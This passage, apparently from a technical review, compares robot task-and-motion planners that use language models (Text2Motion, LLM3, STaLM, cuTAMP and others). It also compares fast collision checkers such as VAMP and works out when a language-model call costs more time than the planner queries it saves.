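The choice matters most when the robot tries to put the mug behind the box, in a gap that is within the arm's reach but has no path to it. An *occlusion fact* describes this failure by naming the box as the obstacle, which a system that reports only collisions and unreachable positions can't do. To compute one, the program plans a path as if the box weren't there, then tests which objects that path would hit, much as PDDLStream's motion and collision streams do.

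Occlusion facts can also mislead the planner. The program tests only one path, so it may report that the box is in the way when another path would go around it. The planner might then move the box unnecessarily.

### Learned feasibility in Text2Motion

Lin, Agia and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Motion*, used neural networks to judge feasibility. Their robot has a library of skills such as picking, placing and pulling. For each skill, one network Q estimates the probability of success from the state s and the skill's continuous parameters a, and another network predicts the next state. For a plan with H skills, an optimiser looks for the parameters that maximise the product

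**Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H).**

Because it chooses all the parameters together, it can grasp a hook at a point that lets the robot pull a block close enough to pick up in the next step.

Text2Motion combines whole-plan generation with step-by-step search. The language model first generates several complete plans, and the optimiser scores them. If none reaches the goal, the model generates several candidate next skills. The planner adds the one with the highest product of language-model probability and estimated feasibility, and the model then generates complete plans again from the predicted new state.

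On six tabletop tasks, each with ten random layouts, Text2Motion solved 82%, while earlier language-model methods solved 13%. The earlier methods checked only whether the next skill was feasible. On tasks with long plans, they completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but solved no more than 20% of the tasks, because early choices made later steps impossible.

In three of Text2Motion's six tasks, the scene description didn't reveal whether an object was out of reach. On these tasks, a version that only wrote whole plans failed to find a plan in 80% of runs. A version that only searched step by step found a plan in more than 90% of runs and solved the task in 40% to 60%, depending on the task. On the other three tasks, writing whole plans worked at least as well as searching step by step. The model in Text2Motion couldn't revise its failed plans because it wasn't told why they had failed, so these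 results don't count against Boomerang's approach.

### Motion-planner calls in LLM³

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) counted motion-planner calls in *LLM3*. In their system, GPT-4 Turbo writes a whole plan, including continuous values such as the coordinates and rotation at which to put down a red box. A sampling-based motion planner then tries each action in turn and stops at the first failure. The next prompt contains the recent plans and, for each action, one of three messages: the final configuration collides with a named object, the arm can't reach it, or it is collision-free and reachable. This loop closely resembles Boomerang, with a motion planner as the world model.

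The robot had to pack boxes into a basket, with at most 20 language-model calls per attempt. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to keep the part of the plan that worked and correct the rest. The table compares this version with and without feedback, over ten attempts per condition. Each cell gives the result with feedback first, then the result without it.

| Condition | Solved (%) | Language-model calls | Motion-planner calls |
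|---|---|---|---|
| Few or small boxes | 100 / 100 | 1.6 / 1.8 | 11.8 / 12.6 |
| Medium load | 100 / 90 | 4.4 / 6.3 | 28.4 / 32 |
| Tight fit | 60 / 40 | 11.4 / 15.1 | 39.8 / 55.3 |
| Larger basket, partly out of reach | 80 / 30 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 50 / 16 |
| Largest basket, partly out of reach | 50 / 30 | 13.5 / 15.8 | 44.8 / 48 |

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that rewrote the whole plan each time, which did about as well. Across both versions, feedback reduced language-model calls in all ten comparisons. They report that it also reduced motion-planner calls, but their figures show this in only six of the ten. A low count of motion-planner calls can simply mean that plans fail early. The figure of 16 is about one call per proposed plan, so unless it is a misprint, most of those plans must have failed almost at once.

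A second experiment fixed the sequence of eight actions and left only the positions of four blocks to choose. Each method ran 50 times.

| How the positions were chosen | Plans tried | Motion-planner calls |
|---|---|---|
| At random within the basket | 109.6 | 663.1 |
| By the language model | 10.8 | 70.2 |
| By the language model, with feedback | 7.9 | 53.2 |

The language model's choice of positions saved about 593 calls, and feedback saved another 17. Most of the benefit therefore came from the positions the model chose before any failure, probably based on the sizes of the blocks and the basket. But the random sampler was a weak baseline because it chose each position independently, so many of its blocks must have overlapped. A quick collision check could have rejected those positions before the motion planner ran.

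Wang and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes kept adjusting the failed action and left earlier ones alone. Lagriffoul and Andres addressed this difficulty with culprit detection.

### STaLM

Lee, Joo and colleagues (2025), in *Prime the search*, use the language model only once, at the start, and leave the rest to a search algorithm. Their method is called STaLM, for Search Tree augmented by Language Model. It plans for a robot that moves objects between a kitchen and a hall separated by a door:

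1. Compute the occlusion facts for the starting state. For each pick and placement, these list the objects and doors in the way.
2. Give GPT-4 Turbo the facts, the goal and the rules for each action. Ask it to list the possible challenges and then write a plan. Request five responses in one batch.
3. Go through each plan and sample continuous values for its actions, stopping at the first action with no feasible values. If a plan reaches the goal, return it.
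4. If all five fail, put every action they tried into a search tree, together with the resulting states. Then run up to 30 rounds of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates action sequences and returns more often to branches that have done well.

The language model chooses which objects to move and where to put them, but not the exact coordinates. To pick up an object, the program plans a path for the robot's base with a roadmap, draws a random gripper orientation, solves the inverse kinematics and moves the arm in a straight line through joint space. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program marks the action as infeasible. The tree search gives a reward of 3 for each goal condition achieved and a penalty of 6 for an infeasible action.

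The tree search also limits how often it tries new continuous values for an action. It adds a set of values only while the action has fewer than 1.5 × n^0.15 sets, where n is the number of visits to the action. If no values are stored from the language model's plans, an action gets its first two sets on its first two visits, a third on the seventh visit and a fourth on the 102nd. Most of the 30 rounds therefore go to new combinations of actions rather than to repeated sampling of one action.

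In the mug task, suppose all five plans open the door, pick up the mug and fail to place it on the shelf. The tree already contains the state with the door open and the gripper empty. The search can continue from there by picking up the box, and the penalty for the failed placement makes it less likely to try that placement again.

#### Results on six problems

Each problem had 50 trials, with a limit of 300 seconds on P1, P2 and P4 and 600 seconds on the others. In P6, a grill is already at its goal on a counter, but it blocks the space where a can of coke and a bottle of wine have to go. The robot has to move the grill, put the can and bottle down and then return the grill to its goal. The table gives the percentage of trials solved.

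| Planner | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaLM | 100 | 100 | 84 | 96 | 88 | 96 |
| Iterative replanning | 100 | 98 | 36 | 22 | 36 | 36 |
| PDDLStream (Adaptive) | 20 | 56 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Tree search alone | 2 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree search with an occlusion heuristic | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Variant of SayCan | 2 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM-MCTS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

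Iterative replanning used the same prompt as STaLM but requested one plan at a time. After a plan failed, it reported the infeasible action to the model and requested a new plan. On the problems it solved, it averaged 163 seconds in P5 and 129 in P6, compared with 233 and 166 for STaLM. However, it solved far fewer problems than STaLM, and those were probably the easier ones.

PDDLStream had the same problem with stored samples that Khodeir and colleagues had measured. On P6, it often stored more than 2,000 gripper poses and base paths, and finding one symbolic plan then took about 100 seconds. The tree search with an occlusion heuristic had geometric information similar to STaLM's, but it recomputed occlusions for every new state and ran out of time on most problems. STaLM computes them only when it calls the language model.

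LLM-MCTS, which scored zero, queries the language model for suggestions throughout the tree search. Each call took 10 to 20 seconds, so a 300-second limit allowed at most 15 to 30 sequential calls. The method was set to run 35 simulations and needed several responses to estimate which actions were promising. Its score therefore reflects the time limit and doesn't show whether its suggestions were good.

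#### What the occlusion facts contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the prompt with and without its two unusual parts, the occlusion facts and the request to list possible challenges. The table again gives the percentage of trials solved.

| Prompt | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 100 | 92 | 64 | 72 | 28 | 32 | 64.7 |
| Challenges only | 98 | 84 | 64 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 56.0 |
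| Occlusion facts only | 100 | 94 | 72 | 38 | 40 | 54 | 66.3 |
| Both parts | 100 | 100 | 84 | 96 | 88 | 96 | 94.0 |

The occlusion facts alone raised the mean by less than two percentage points, and on P4 they reduced success from 72% to 38%. The request to list challenges alone lowered the mean. Together, they raised it by 29 points. According to Lee and colleagues, without the request the model often ignored the facts and wrote plans that picked up blocked objects. Without the facts, it had no geometric information to identify the challenges.

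Even with both parts, GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes that the tree search had to repair. Some plans violated an action's preconditions, and others achieved only part of the goal. In one response to P3, the model treated the name of the target counter as an error and put the milk and coke on a different counter. On P5 and P6, it often put the grill on the counter first, which left no room for anything else. The occlusion facts describe only what is in the way at the start, not the grill's size or the space it will take up later.

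### Why one failed attempt is weak evidence against a plan

On P3 to P6, only a small share of continuous values work, so a correct plan often fails the first time the planner tries to refine it. Lee and colleagues found that, in iterative replanning, the model commonly attributed such failures to the plan and replaced it, even though more sampling would have made it work. They don't report how often this happened, but it becomes more likely as plans get longer.

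Suppose a correct plan has eight actions, and the sampler finds usable values for each with probability 0.8. The plan has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of succeeding on the first attempt. A model that writes a new plan after every failure would abandon this correct plan the other 83% of the time.

Boomerang could safely abandon a failed plan in Blocksworld because the world model was deterministic. With a randomised motion planner, an error message describes only one attempt with one set of values, so the same plan might succeed on another attempt. LAZY allows for this by lowering an action's priority slightly with each failure, and STaLM similarly keeps the failed plan in its tree.

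*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) provides direct evidence for retrying, using a robot that pours drinks. Claude Sonnet 4 identifies which container the user wants to pour from and which to pour into, and the robot then follows a fixed sequence of picking, moving, pouring and placing. Before the motion planner runs, a separate program rejects any request that lacks a required field, has a value outside the permitted range or names an object that isn't in the scene. This avoids calling the motion planner on invalid requests.

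The robot completed 72.5% of 40 trials across four tasks when it could retry failed steps, and 25% when it could not. The sequence of actions was the same either way, so the retries helped by finding different motions for the same plan. Hong and colleagues explain that many failures were temporary, such as when the solver found no arm configuration for a grasp. With ten trials per task, the result for each task is uncertain, but the overall difference is too large to be due to chance.

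### Images after repeated failures

Retrying can't help if the plan is impossible, so the planner must eventually look for another. Kwon and Kim (2025), in *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling*, set a fixed limit on retries. Their planner generates up to 30 symbolic plans with a classical planner and combines them into a graph. It then explores the graph one action at a time, using a motion planner to find each movement and a physics simulator to check, for example, that the object doesn't slip from the gripper. When it can't continue from a state, it samples new values up to five times.

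If all five retries fail, it calls GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text. The model receives pictures of the current state, a description of the goal and of the search tree so far, and the reasons for the failures. An attempt can fail because the arm can't reach the target, the final configuration is in collision, the motion planner found no path, or the object moved when it shouldn't have. The third reason covers the gap behind the box, which LLM³'s messages can't describe. The model then picks an earlier state to continue from.

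Kwon and Kim tested their planner on 40 Blocksworld problems with a simulated robot and 40 problems in a cluttered kitchen, with a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Planner | Blocksworld | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| Without the model's choice of where to go back | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| LLM³ | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| PDDLStream (Adaptive) | 45.0 | 7.5 |

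PDDLStream was the fastest on the easiest Blocksworld problems, averaging 0.8 seconds compared with 67 seconds for the full planner, but it solved none of the largest ones. In the kitchen, LLM³ kept choosing positions on the stove where the food would collide, even after feedback. Kwon and Kim's planner avoided this by using a sampler to choose the coordinates.

The planner solved seven more problems in Blocksworld and three more in the kitchen when the model chose where to backtrack. The difference in the kitchen could easily be due to chance. Kwon and Kim suggest that backtracking to a different action helps less there because the main difficulty is finding a feasible motion. The comparison also doesn't show what the images contributed, because the planner without this step backtracked to the first unexplored state it found, which removed the images, the failure reasons and the model's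 judgement all at once.

An image can also help before the planner tries anything. In *LLM-GROP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a mobile robot set a dining table. A language model chose where the fork, knife and plate should go. A vision model then used an overhead image to estimate how likely the robot was to get to each possible standing position and reach the object from there. The robot completed 84.4% of the real-world trials. As in Text2Motion, a learned estimate replaces some of the feasibility testing.

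### A larger study with less favourable results

The studies so far mostly present a new method that beats older ones. Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, instead tested whether a language model can replace parts of an existing planner. The study began with two engineered planners. One was Adaptive PDDLStream, and the other, Bilevel, finds a symbolic plan and then searches thoroughly for continuous values before it tries another. A language model took over one of four jobs in each planner:

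| Job | What the language model supplies | Geometry in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planning | A sequence of actions | None |
| Sampling | Positions for objects or robots | Sizes, surfaces and earlier attempts |
| Both, separately | Actions and positions, in separate calls | Only in the calls for positions |
| Both, together | Actions and positions in one response | Every object and every earlier sample |

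Each combination had one version that reasoned at length before answering and one that answered directly, for 16 planners in total. The engineered parts of the system checked every answer and reported any failure in the next prompt.

The problems came from three domains in the PDDLStream paper. Two appeared earlier: Blocked, where a red box obstructs the nearer of two blue ones, and Packing, here with three to five boxes. In the third, Rovers, two vehicles collect samples, take photographs and send the results to a lander. The study used three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini), with 50 trials per condition and a 300-second limit. Of the 13,750 runs, 550 used no language model.

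In every domain, the engineered planners' success rates were statistically indistinguishable from the best, and they were faster than all the language-model versions. In Rovers, every language-model version did poorly. Direct answers were at least as successful as long reasoning in 129 of 132 comparisons, though many of the differences were not significant. Direct answers contained more mistakes, but they came quickly, and the engineered planner could reject the bad ones. The language-model versions did best when the model produced many quick guesses and conventional algorithms handled the geometry.

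Timeouts caused most of the failures, but some models also declared solvable problems impossible. Such false declarations were the main cause of failure for most of the direct versions with GPT-5 mini. This is a more serious form of the error that Lee and colleagues observed, because the planner stops instead of moving on to another plan.

Language models did best when they sampled positions. With Gemini 3 Flash, the direct sampling version of Adaptive matched the engineered planner's success rate even with five boxes in the small area. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that a language model can choose sensible positions. But the engineered planner solved the same problems faster with ordinary random samples, which suggests that much of LLM³'s advantage in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from comparing it with a weak random sampler.

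When the model had to supply actions and positions together, the symbolic plans in its direct answers contained many more errors, such as picking up a box before moving to it. Mendez-Mendez attributes this to geometric details in the prompt drawing the model's attention away from the rules. But the prompt also asked the model to choose positions and keep the total cost of the actions low, so the harder task may have caused some of the errors.

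### Whether the two studies conflict

Lee and colleagues found that geometric information improved plans and that a language model helped their planner solve problems that PDDLStream could not. Mendez-Mendez found the reverse on both points. Differences between the experiments can explain most of the disagreement.

The two studies supplied geometric information in different forms. An occlusion fact identifies the object that is in the way, so the model can treat it like any other condition of an action. Mendez-Mendez supplied sizes, positions and paths as raw data, from which the model would have had to work out what blocked what. In the Blocked domain, for example, the symbolic rules don't include the condition that the red box must move before the robot can pick up the nearer blue one, and most versions that used a language model only for symbolic planning struggled there. An occlusion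 fact would have provided the missing condition, but neither study tested one in that domain.

The planners also differ in how often they call the language model. STaLM calls it once and then searches without it. In Mendez-Mendez's planners, the model replaces a component that the planner uses repeatedly, so each new request adds a delay. Delays from repeated calls also caused LLM-MCTS to fail in Lee and colleagues' own experiments.

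The baseline's performance depended heavily on the choice of problems. Both studies used Adaptive PDDLStream as the baseline. It solved at most 56% of the trials on any of Lee and colleagues' problems but matched the best planner in all of Mendez-Mendez's domains. Lee and colleagues designed problems in which objects and doors block one another, so PDDLStream accumulates many samples before it finds a plan. Mendez-Mendez used problems that PDDLStream's creators had chosen, which left little room for improvement over the baseline.

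Mendez-Mendez's results are the better guide to whether a language model should replace part of a working planner, because the study is much larger and tests each difference for significance. They don't rule out Lee and colleagues' proposal to use the model's output as a starting point for a search that is otherwise too slow. A direct test would run STaLM on Mendez-Mendez's domains and add a version of PDDLStream that starts from the language model's plans.

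### Training on solver results

All the language models in Mendez-Mendez's study planned without special training or worked examples. In *M3P-R1*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the results of its own queries. Their model writes code that states the whole task as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no choices and continuous values, rather than a list of actions. A solver then looks for the choices and the motion together, so each query runs the solver on the whole problem.

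The tasks include planning footsteps, flying a drone around obstacles, grasping objects, and combinations of these. The model can call 23 ready-made functions for the geometry of the individual tasks. For combined tasks, it has to write the connecting conditions itself, such as where a walking robot and a drone should meet.

Training began with 100 example programs and continued with reinforcement learning on 1,040 problems, including the 100 from the examples. For each problem, the model wrote several programs, and the solver ran them all. A program earned reward for using the right format, calling the functions that an expert solution used, running without errors and producing a valid motion. Training then made the programs that earned more reward than others for the same problem more likely.

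On 276 test problems, the trained model solved 91.7% of the single tasks and 80.9% of the combined ones. GPT-5.2, given only a prompt, solved 65.3% and 40.3%. The trained model needs only one program and one solver run for each new problem, because it learned from failed programs during training. If a robot often faces similar problems, it could eventually save more queries than the training used. The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, since the test problems involved the same kinds of task as the training problems.

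## When a language-model call costs more than the query it saves

Under the cost equation, an extra language-model call shortens planning only if the queries it removes would have taken longer than the call. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a call to GPT-4 Turbo took 10 to 20 seconds. The conventional motion planners described at the start take 17 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds for a typical query, so a call had to remove at least seven queries to save time. Newer planners have cut query times by a factor of several hundred.

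### How VAMP checks eight configurations at once

VAMP (Vector Accelerated Motion Planning), a planner built by Thomason and colleagues, uses SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instructions, which almost every modern processor supports. Each instruction applies the same arithmetic to several numbers at once, typically eight. This lets VAMP calculate where the robot would be in eight configurations and test them all for collisions together. If any of the eight is in collision, VAMP rejects the whole batch.

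Conventional collision checkers are hard to speed up this way because they follow different steps for each configuration, depending on which parts of the robot are near an obstacle. VAMP represents the robot as a set of spheres and the obstacles as simple shapes such as boxes and cylinders. A compiler turns the robot's description file into a fixed list of calculations with very little branching. The program tests each sphere for collision right after calculating its position, so it can stop at the first collision without working out where the rest of the arm is.

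VAMP also spreads the eight configurations along the motion, in a pattern that Thomason and colleagues call a rake. Suppose a motion has 32 configurations, numbered 0 to 31, and an obstacle blocks numbers 17 to 21. A conventional checker that starts at 0 and goes in order finds the collision on its 18th check. If VAMP checked the configurations in order, eight at a time, it would find the collision in the third batch. With the rake, the first batch contains numbers 0, 4, 8, ..., 28, so it finds the collision at number 20. Neighbouring configurations tend to be free or blocked together, so checking distant ones is more likely to find a collision early.

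The table shows VAMP's times in milliseconds on the same problems and desktop computer as the conventional planners.

| Robot | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Median speed-up over MoveIt | Median speed-up over PyBullet/OMPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 410 times | 530 times |
| Fetch | 1.12 | 6.25 | 25.16 | 220 times | 410 times |
| Baxter | 2.32 | 6.68 | 22.97 | 160 times | 650 times |

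VAMP still runs RRT-Connect, with the same samples and checking resolution as the conventional planners, so the speed-up comes from faster calculation rather than a better search method. Even on a small computer that uses at most 7 watts, the median planning time for the Panda arm was 0.29 milliseconds.

Thomason and colleagues suggest that roboticists should reconsider algorithms designed around slow motion planning. Lazy search, which postpones edge checks, is an obvious candidate. In Mandalika and colleagues' arm experiments, checking an edge took about 30 times as long as rewiring a vertex. If edge checks became a hundred times faster and rewiring did not, a check would take less than a third as long as a rewiring. Lazy search would then often lose more time on rewiring than it saved on checks.

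### Cameras, GPUs and several arms

VAMP requires the shape and position of every obstacle. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may have only a depth camera, which produces a *point cloud*, thousands of points on the surfaces it can see. Ramsey, Kingston and colleagues (2024), in *Collision-Affording Point Trees*, adapted VAMP to such data. Their method divides space into cells, and each cell stores all the points that a robot sphere centred in it could touch. To test a sphere, the program finds its cell in a fixed number of steps and checks only the points stored there. A test takes about 10 nanoseconds on average, compared with 309 for the next fastest method and about 10,000 for OctoMap, which is common in robotics software.

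For the Panda, the median planning time with a point cloud was 0.10 milliseconds, but the median time from camera data to finished path was about 6 milliseconds. On average, thinning the points took 2.7 milliseconds and building the cells took 4.3 milliseconds, while planning made up less than 3% of the total. Several queries about the same scene can share this preparation, but a planner that simulates moving the box would need to update the points for the new state. Ramsey and colleagues also thinned the cloud more heavily than their safety proof allows, and relied on tests to confirm that this did not produce invalid paths.

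*pRRTC* (Huang, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) moved RRT-Connect to a graphics processor (GPU). It makes hundreds of attempts at once to extend the two trees, and each attempt checks all the configurations along a motion in parallel. The table compares it with VAMP on another computer, again in milliseconds.

| Robot | Planner | Median | Mean | Slowest problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | VAMP | 0.08 | 0.23 | 3.8 |
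| Panda | pRRTC | 0.76 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| Fetch | VAMP | 2.40 | 13.85 | 393 |
| Fetch | pRRTC | 2.46 | 4.23 | 51 |
| Baxter | VAMP | 5.96 | 16.53 | 731 |
| Baxter | pRRTC | 8.25 | 10.75 | 511 |

The GPU doesn't help with a typical query, but it shortens the slow ones, which matters to a planner that makes many queries. These times exclude scene setup. pRRTC can't yet use point clouds, and it works best in scenes with fewer than 20 simple shapes, which fit in the GPU's fastest memory.

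Planning for several arms remains slower. VAMP-MR, by Huang and colleagues, applies VAMP's method to groups of arms. In two fairly open settings, it checks a random motion in less than 0.04 milliseconds, 109 to 148 times as fast as FCL. Collision checking still takes up 90% of RRT-Connect's planning time with four arms, because the planner treats them as a single robot with 28 joints and has to check many motions. In a demonstration with three real arms, the median planning time was 0.16 seconds, and the slowest of 11 queries took 2.36 seconds.

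Faster collision checks can also reduce motion planning to a small part of the total computation time. For two arms assembling a 258-brick LEGO chair, VAMP-MR cut the total from 845 seconds to 59, of which motion planning took only 0.9 seconds. Most of the rest was spent working out when one arm has to wait for the other, which also requires many collision checks.

### Testing thousands of values for one plan skeleton

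Task and motion planning multiplies queries because every grasp and placement in a skeleton needs a value. cuTAMP, the planner by Shen and colleagues, tests thousands of combinations of these values together on a GPU. For each skeleton, it follows four steps:

1. Sample a large batch of *particles*. Each particle is a complete set of values for the skeleton, with a grasp, a placement and an arm configuration wherever one is needed.
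2. Calculate a cost for each particle, **J(x) = Σ λ_c J_c(x)**, where J_c measures how badly the particle violates constraint c and λ_c is the weight of that constraint.
3. Adjust all the particles at once in the direction that lowers their costs, and repeat.
4. Return the particles that satisfy every constraint. If there are none when the time runs out, try another skeleton.

The cost combines all the constraints, so step 3 can move one object to make room for another. If the two collide, sampling alone can only discard that combination and draw a new one.

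| Problem | Particles | Solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack one block between walls | 256 | 30 of 30 | 0.10 s |
| Put two books on a shelf with an obstacle | 512 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 s |
| Press three buttons, two of them only reachable with a stick | 512 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 s |
| Pack five interlocking blocks, default weights | 4,096 | 50 of 50 | 12.2 s |
| Pack five interlocking blocks, tuned weights | 1,024 | 50 of 50 | 5.4 s |

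On the five-block problem, only about 0.3% of the optimised particles satisfied every constraint, so a planner that optimised one at a time would need roughly 340 attempts for each success. Sampling without optimisation never solved the problem. cuTAMP's running time on it stayed about the same up to 512 particles, so it makes more sense to measure running time per skeleton than per particle.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the language model's choice of block positions saved hundreds of motion-planner calls, but good positions help much less when a GPU can optimise thousands of random ones. It may still be worth calling the model to choose the skeleton, since a problem with many objects can have thousands of skeletons and cuTAMP doesn't search through them in parallel.

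Even there, cuTAMP has a fast alternative. After sampling, it counts how many particles satisfy each constraint and heavily penalises any skeleton with a constraint that no particle satisfies. It also skips other skeletons that contain the same failed combination of constraints. With 512 particles on the button problem, the first skeleton it chose to optimise worked in all ten trials.

The times in the table don't include planning the final motions, which takes a few hundred milliseconds per motion. cuTAMP first finds good configurations for the start and end of each motion, then calls a motion planner on one satisfying particle after another until it finds a path. This nearly always worked in the experiments, but it would fail for the gap behind the box in the mug example. Every particle that put the mug there could satisfy the constraints on the end configurations, and the motion planner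 would still find no path for any of them.

### The break-even point

A language-model call that takes c_m seconds saves time if it removes more than c_m / c_q queries, where c_q is the average time per query. The table shows c_m / c_q for a 15-second call, which is in the middle of the range that Lee and colleagues reported for their 2024 model.

| Planner and robot | Median query time | Queries in 15 s, from the median | Queries in 15 s, from the mean |
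|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet/OMPL, Baxter | 1.5 s | 10 | 3.5 |
| MoveIt, Panda | 16.6 ms | 900 | 640 |
| VAMP with a point cloud, Panda | 6.1 ms | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| VAMP, Baxter | 2.3 ms | 6,500 | 2,200 |
| VAMP, Panda | 0.04 ms | 375,000 | 150,000 |

The figures based on the mean are the better guide for a planner that makes many queries.

The break-even number of queries is proportional to how long the call takes. A 1.5-second call would have to remove a tenth as many queries as the 15-second call in the table, which is still 15,000 mean VAMP queries for the Panda. Reasoning models can be much slower. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a model that writes 15,000 tokens before it answers takes 150 seconds, which multiplies every number in the table by ten.

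The same calculation applies to Boomerang. On Blocksworld, it made 5.7 language-model calls per problem and saved only 2.5 queries compared with the classical planner. If each step of the classical planner's search required a real query, Boomerang would finish sooner only if a query took more than 2.3 times as long as a call, or about 34 seconds with 15-second calls. In Logistics, without the query cap, it needed about 66 fewer queries, so with the same number of calls it would finish sooner if a query took more than 1.3 seconds. Boomerang could therefore save time with PyBullet on Baxter in a domain like Logistics, but not in one like Blocksworld.

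Even when queries are fast, the number a search needs can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten actions available in every state, a search that tries everything up to a depth of five makes 111,110 queries. At VAMP's mean time for the Panda, that takes 11 seconds, less than one language-model call. With MoveIt it would take about 44 minutes. But at a depth of eight, even VAMP would need about three hours, so a 15-second call that led directly to the right skeleton would be well worth making.

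### Shorter time limits for failed queries

These averages include only successful queries. With the 5-second time limit assumed for the mug task, three failed queries take as long as one 15-second language-model call, even if the motion planner is fast when a path exists. A language model that identifies impossible actions could therefore still save time overall.

However, a faster planner also allows a shorter time limit. VAMP solved every Panda problem in the pRRTC comparison within 3.8 milliseconds, so a limit of 10 milliseconds would have been enough. A 15-second call would then have to prevent 1,500 failures to break even. Ten attempts to put the mug in the gap behind the box would take 0.1 seconds instead of 50. The slowest Baxter problem took 731 milliseconds, so with a limit of one second, a call would break even if it prevented 15 failures, which is much more plausible.

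A short time limit based on benchmark problems could be too short for others, since a feasible query in a tighter kitchen could take longer than any in the benchmark. Thomason and colleagues suggest that very fast planning could provide empirical evidence that no path exists, since a planner can make so many attempts, but this evidence would not be a proof.

### Where queries are still expensive

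VAMP and its successors are fast because they only check the geometry of rigid shapes for collisions. They can check the configurations along a motion in any order, since whether one is in collision doesn't depend on the others. When a robot pushes a box or pours a drink, each moment depends on the one before, so a physics simulator has to calculate them in sequence. High-fidelity simulations take even longer because they use smaller time steps and more detailed models of contact. Shen and colleagues leave contact-rich manipulation to future work.

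Rope, cloth and loose grains are difficult because they have no fixed shape that a geometric checker could test, so some researchers use neural networks to predict how they will move. LaLa-World, Song and colleagues' model, predicts a compressed representation of the next camera image. Planning with it succeeded in 67% of trials with rope and 58% with granular material, although the standard errors were 10 and 14 percentage points.

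Models that generate the whole image are slower still. Song and colleagues compared LaLa-World with a video-generation model of similar size, trained on the same data. The video model generates an image through a series of *denoising* steps, which gradually turn random noise into a picture. Planning took 2.9 times as long with the video model as with LaLa-World when the video model used one denoising step, and 13.9 times as long when it used five. They estimated that testing the video model with 50 steps would take about 25 days on eight high-end GPUs.

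A better processor can't speed up physical trials. In Huang and colleagues' demonstration with three arms, each movement took about 7 seconds, so a 15-second call would save time overall if it avoided three movements. The saving would often be larger, since someone may have to put the objects back after a failed trial or replace a broken mug.

### Language models with a slow world model

When Song and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with a sampling optimiser, both planning with LaLa-World, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and included two robot tasks. After each round, the optimiser keeps the action sequences predicted to end closest to the goal and samples new ones near them. The language models instead receive each sequence's predicted final distance from the goal and revise their proposals. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, or a score out of 100 for DROID, with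 the number of simulated sequences per trial in brackets.

| Task | Sampling optimiser | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (navigation) | 95.8 (9,000) | 100.0 (90) | 91.3 (8) |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 56.2 (9,000) | 31.2 (90) | 26.1 (24) |
| RoboCasa (reaching) | 40.6 (54,000) | 53.1 (80) | 17.4 (96) |
| DROID (real-robot data) | 40.2 (4,500) | 36.2 (40) | 44.7 (48) |

The language models needed at most about a hundredth as many simulations as the optimiser, but the quality of their plans varied a lot. Both did much worse than the optimiser on PointMaze, and Song and colleagues see room for improvement on tasks that require precise control. A language model can easily plan a route around a wall, but it has more trouble finding the exact force for each step. The comparison includes the optimiser only at its full budget, so it doesn't show how often the optimiser would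 succeed with 90 sequences.

Whether these savings shorten planning depends on the simulator's speed. On the Wall task, Claude Opus 5 used three rounds. At one 15-second call per round, the calls would take 45 seconds and avoid 8,910 simulations, so planning would finish sooner if the simulations took more than about 5 milliseconds each on average. A GPU runs many simulations in parallel, so this average is much lower than the time for a single simulation. A video model that takes 13.9 times as long would be far more likely to exceed the threshold.

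### Planners that save language-model calls

If queries are fast and calls are slow, the planner should make as few calls as possible and query freely. Pendurkar and Sharon designed their version of Levin Tree Search for a fixed number of language-model calls. Tree of Thoughts and Tree of Interaction use many of their calls to rate states. Levin Tree Search needs no ratings because its d/π ranking uses probabilities the model already produced when it wrote the plans.

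This ranking also stops the search from committing too early. Suppose the model gives "pick up the mug" a probability of 0.51 and "pick up the box" 0.49. Two equally likely next steps follow the mug, and only one follows the box. A depth-first search that follows the likelier action explores everything after "pick up the mug" before it tries the box. Levin Tree Search gives each of the two continuations after the mug a value of 2 / (0.51 × 0.5) = 7.8, and the continuation after the box a value of 2 / 0.49 = 4.1. It expands the option with the lowest value first, so it switches to the box after one step.

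Within a fixed budget, Levin Tree Search was at least as accurate as the other search methods on Blocksworld, logic puzzles and sorting, with four language models. Its guarantee limits the number of steps before the search reaches a complete answer, but that answer may be wrong, and the guarantee covers only the continuations that the model wrote. A robot planner could use its world model to reject wrong answers and continue the search, but the guarantee would then no longer limit the total number of calls. The method also needs the language model's probabilities, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

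*GATS* goes further and makes no language-model calls during planning if it already has rules or statistics for every action. It tries each available action at least once, then returns more often to those that lead closer to the goal. When two action sequences lead to the same state, it merges them so they share all later results. It solved all 100 synthetic tasks. LATS, a tree search in which a language model proposes actions and rates states, solved 92% with 37 calls per task.

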